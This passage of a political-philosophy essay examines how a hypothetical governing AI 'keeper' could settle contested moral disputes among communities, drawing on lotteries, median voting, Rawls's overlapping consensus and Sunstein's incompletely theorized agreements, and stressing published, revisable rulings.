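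The keeper has to choose the options in a lottery, even though the method looks more neutral because the draw doesn't depend on anybody's values. If the options are "persons" and "not persons", the copies have an even chance of being ruled persons. If the keeper adds "persons with half a vote", the chance of full personhood drops to a third. In December 1969 the United States drew birth dates to decide the order in which to call up young men for the Vietnam War. The draw involved no judgement about who deserved to go, but the law had already excluded women. Lotteries work well when everyone agrees that the claims are equally good, as when two communities want the same fishing ground. Tossing a coin over whether 127 million beings are persons would treat both answers as equally acceptable, which almost nobody believes they are.

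The keeper could also leave things as they are. The US Sentencing Commission did something similar when its seven members couldn't agree on whether punishment should match what offenders deserve or deter others. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes that the Commission based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past. This got the members to agree, but Sunstein admits that the old sentences may have reflected ignorance or prejudice. The keeper would also have to choose which date's conditions to preserve, since there were no copies before Calder started copying and 127 million seven months later.

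### When a procedure is enough

All these procedures need inputs they can't supply themselves, but this is a problem only when people disagree about the inputs. Nobody disputes which communities should vote on a shipping lane, for example. The regress is most damaging when the question is who counts, because the answer determines who may take part in the procedure.

Acceptable risk is easier to settle by procedure. Each community could submit the highest yearly risk of a plague it will tolerate, and the keeper could adopt the median. A community that wants a stricter limit than the median gains nothing by exaggerating, because submitting an even lower number wouldn't move the median. The keeper could then enforce a precise limit without deciding how to weigh future generations against sick children. The communities would still have to agree that each gets one number and no veto, but that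 is a meta-value they can adopt before they know which disputes they will lose.

If the community with the sacred shrine loses, it needn't think the middle number is right. Walzer observes that people who lose a vote in an assembly usually concede only that it is right to enforce the majority's policy for now. A jury's verdict also has authority because of the system that produced it, even though everyone knows juries make mistakes. The losers can obey without giving up their beliefs, which the framework was supposed to make possible.

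Procedures work less well when the losers believe the result is a crime. A vegan could accept a vote on the price of grain, but she would see a vote to allow a slaughterhouse as a vote for murder. She might still obey because she doesn't want a war, or because she hopes to win next time.

### Agreement for different reasons

Communities may also be able to accept the same ruling without sharing the value behind it. John Rawls proposed something like this in *Political Liberalism* (1993), which he called an overlapping consensus. People with very different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. One community might accept "anyone may leave" because it thinks God wants only willing believers, and another because it thinks people own themselves. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which people keep only until they are strong enough to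 break it.

An overlapping consensus would make the framework much more stable, but Rawls expected one only among people he called reasonable, who are willing to offer others fair terms and keep to them. The farmers who believe that a child who leaves will lose her soul may not meet that standard, and whoever applies it is deciding whose objections count. Agreeing on a principle also doesn't settle how it applies to particular cases. Sunstein points out that people who agree that murder is wrong still disagree about abortion. American legislators often agree that regulations should be "reasonable" or "feasible" and leave an agency to decide what that means. The keeper would likewise have to decide what the communities' agreed principles mean.

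Sunstein is more interested in agreement that starts from particular cases. In an "incompletely theorized agreement", people accept a result and a modest explanation for it without agreeing on the deeper theory. For example, people can support the same law protecting endangered species because they believe humans have duties to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Such agreements also make defeat less bitter, because the losing side loses one decision without being told that its deepest beliefs are false.

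The communities could agree to close Calder's game for different reasons. One might want to close it because the characters may suffer, another because enjoying cruelty corrupts the players, and a third because its scripture forbids images of torture. If enough communities agreed, the keeper could close the game without deciding whether the characters feel anything. The ruling wouldn't be thick in the usual sense, since it wouldn't depend on any one of these values.

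Such agreements can fail in the next case. If Calder proved that the characters felt nothing, the community that worried about suffering would let the game reopen, but the one that worried about corruption would not. Closing the game also doesn't settle whether the characters may vote. Sunstein's example of such an agreement was *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that protected abortion in the United States. He noted that judges could agree to keep it for several reasons, such as respect for precedent, privacy or women's equality. But the disagreement about the moral status of the fetus continued, and the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, after judges who opposed it had become a majority.

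Sunstein was also writing about judges. He thinks they should avoid grand theories partly because they sit on panels with people who disagree with them, and because voters and legislators can debate those theories elsewhere. A single AI has no colleagues to agree with, and a sovereign AI might leave no legislature with any power. So to reach agreements of this kind, a keeper would need a panel drawn from many communities and an assembly where people could openly debate the theories the panel avoided.

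### How much each case leaves contested

The hard cases differ a great deal in how much contested content a ruling needs. The grades in the table are rough.

| Case | What communities can mostly agree on | What stays contested | Contested content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks at the border | Nobody may invade | Almost nothing | Very low |
| Smoke that kills crops, as at Trail | Dead crops are a loss | How much damage is "serious" | Low |
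| Laboratories that might release a plague | A 9.5 percent yearly risk is too high | How far to cut it | Low at first, then higher |
| A girl who refuses a marriage | She has said no | Whether her family may overrule her | Moderate |
| Haze over a sacred mountain | How thick the haze is | What the view is worth | High |
| Broadcasts that lead to smaller families | Women have fewer children | Whether that is a loss | High |
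| An infant who needs a transfusion | She will die without it | Whether her life matters more than her parents' belief about her soul | Very high |
| Calder's copies | Creating miserable minds is bad | Which programs have minds, and what they are owed | Very high |
| Cattle | How many die | Whether killing them wrongs them | Very high |

When communities disagree about an amount, the keeper can often rely less on contested moral judgments. It can set the limit on risk at a middle number, and it can give each community an equal allowance of protected places, which can save at least some sacred mountains without anyone having to put a value on them. Neither method helps with the dispute over the cattle, because giving each community one vote for its people already assumes that the cattle have no vote.

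Consent is easy to apply when a girl says no, but it gives little guidance about a copy that Calder designed to say yes. Applying the same word can therefore require almost no moral judgement in one case and a great deal in another.

### Whether a few thick rulings would defeat the purpose

A keeper that used procedures wherever they worked would still have to make some thick rulings, for example about infants and digital minds. People wanted meta-values partly because they feared losing a contest to write an all-powerful AI's moral code, and partly because today's morality may be mistaken. A few thick rulings need not bring back either problem, as long as the communities can see and change the values behind them.

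Mushkani accepts that an AI system has to simplify contested ideas, and considers this legitimate if the system's scope is limited, its designers explain their choices and record dissent, and the people affected can appeal or demand revisions. Mayer would make police departments publish how heavily they weigh violent crime against minor offences, so that outsiders could check their systems against the stated priorities. A keeper could likewise publish a ruling that a 10 percent chance of suffering is enough to close a game, name the communities that objected, and reopen the question after five years. Sunstein adds that narrow agreements leave room for moral change. Judges who once compared homosexuality to incest could later find the comparison bizarre, whereas a complete theory might have fixed the old view in place.

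Some rulings are hard to revise, however. If the keeper lets Calder delete its copies, no later ruling can bring them back. If it gives the copies the vote, they can use their majority to keep it. The keeper could prefer whatever leaves more options open, such as storing the copies until people know more. For the infant, that seems to favour the transfusion, because if she lives she can still choose her parents' religion. But her parents may believe that the transfusion damages her soul forever, which would make it the irreversible choice for them. So a rule in favour of keeping options open is fairly thin only when everyone agrees about what can be undone.

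A small number of rulings can also do a lot of damage if the same communities always lose. Suppose the keeper makes five thick rulings, and each goes against thirty of the hundred communities. If the thirty are chosen at random each time, the chance that a given community loses all five is 0.3 to the power of 5, or about 0.24 percent, so probably none of the hundred does. Nearly every community then wins sometimes and has a reason to stay in the framework. But moral views tend to cluster, so a community that rejects the transfusion may also object to digital persons and compulsory lessons. If the same thirty communities lose every time, they will say that the other seventy have imposed a moral code on them after all, even if the code has only five rules.
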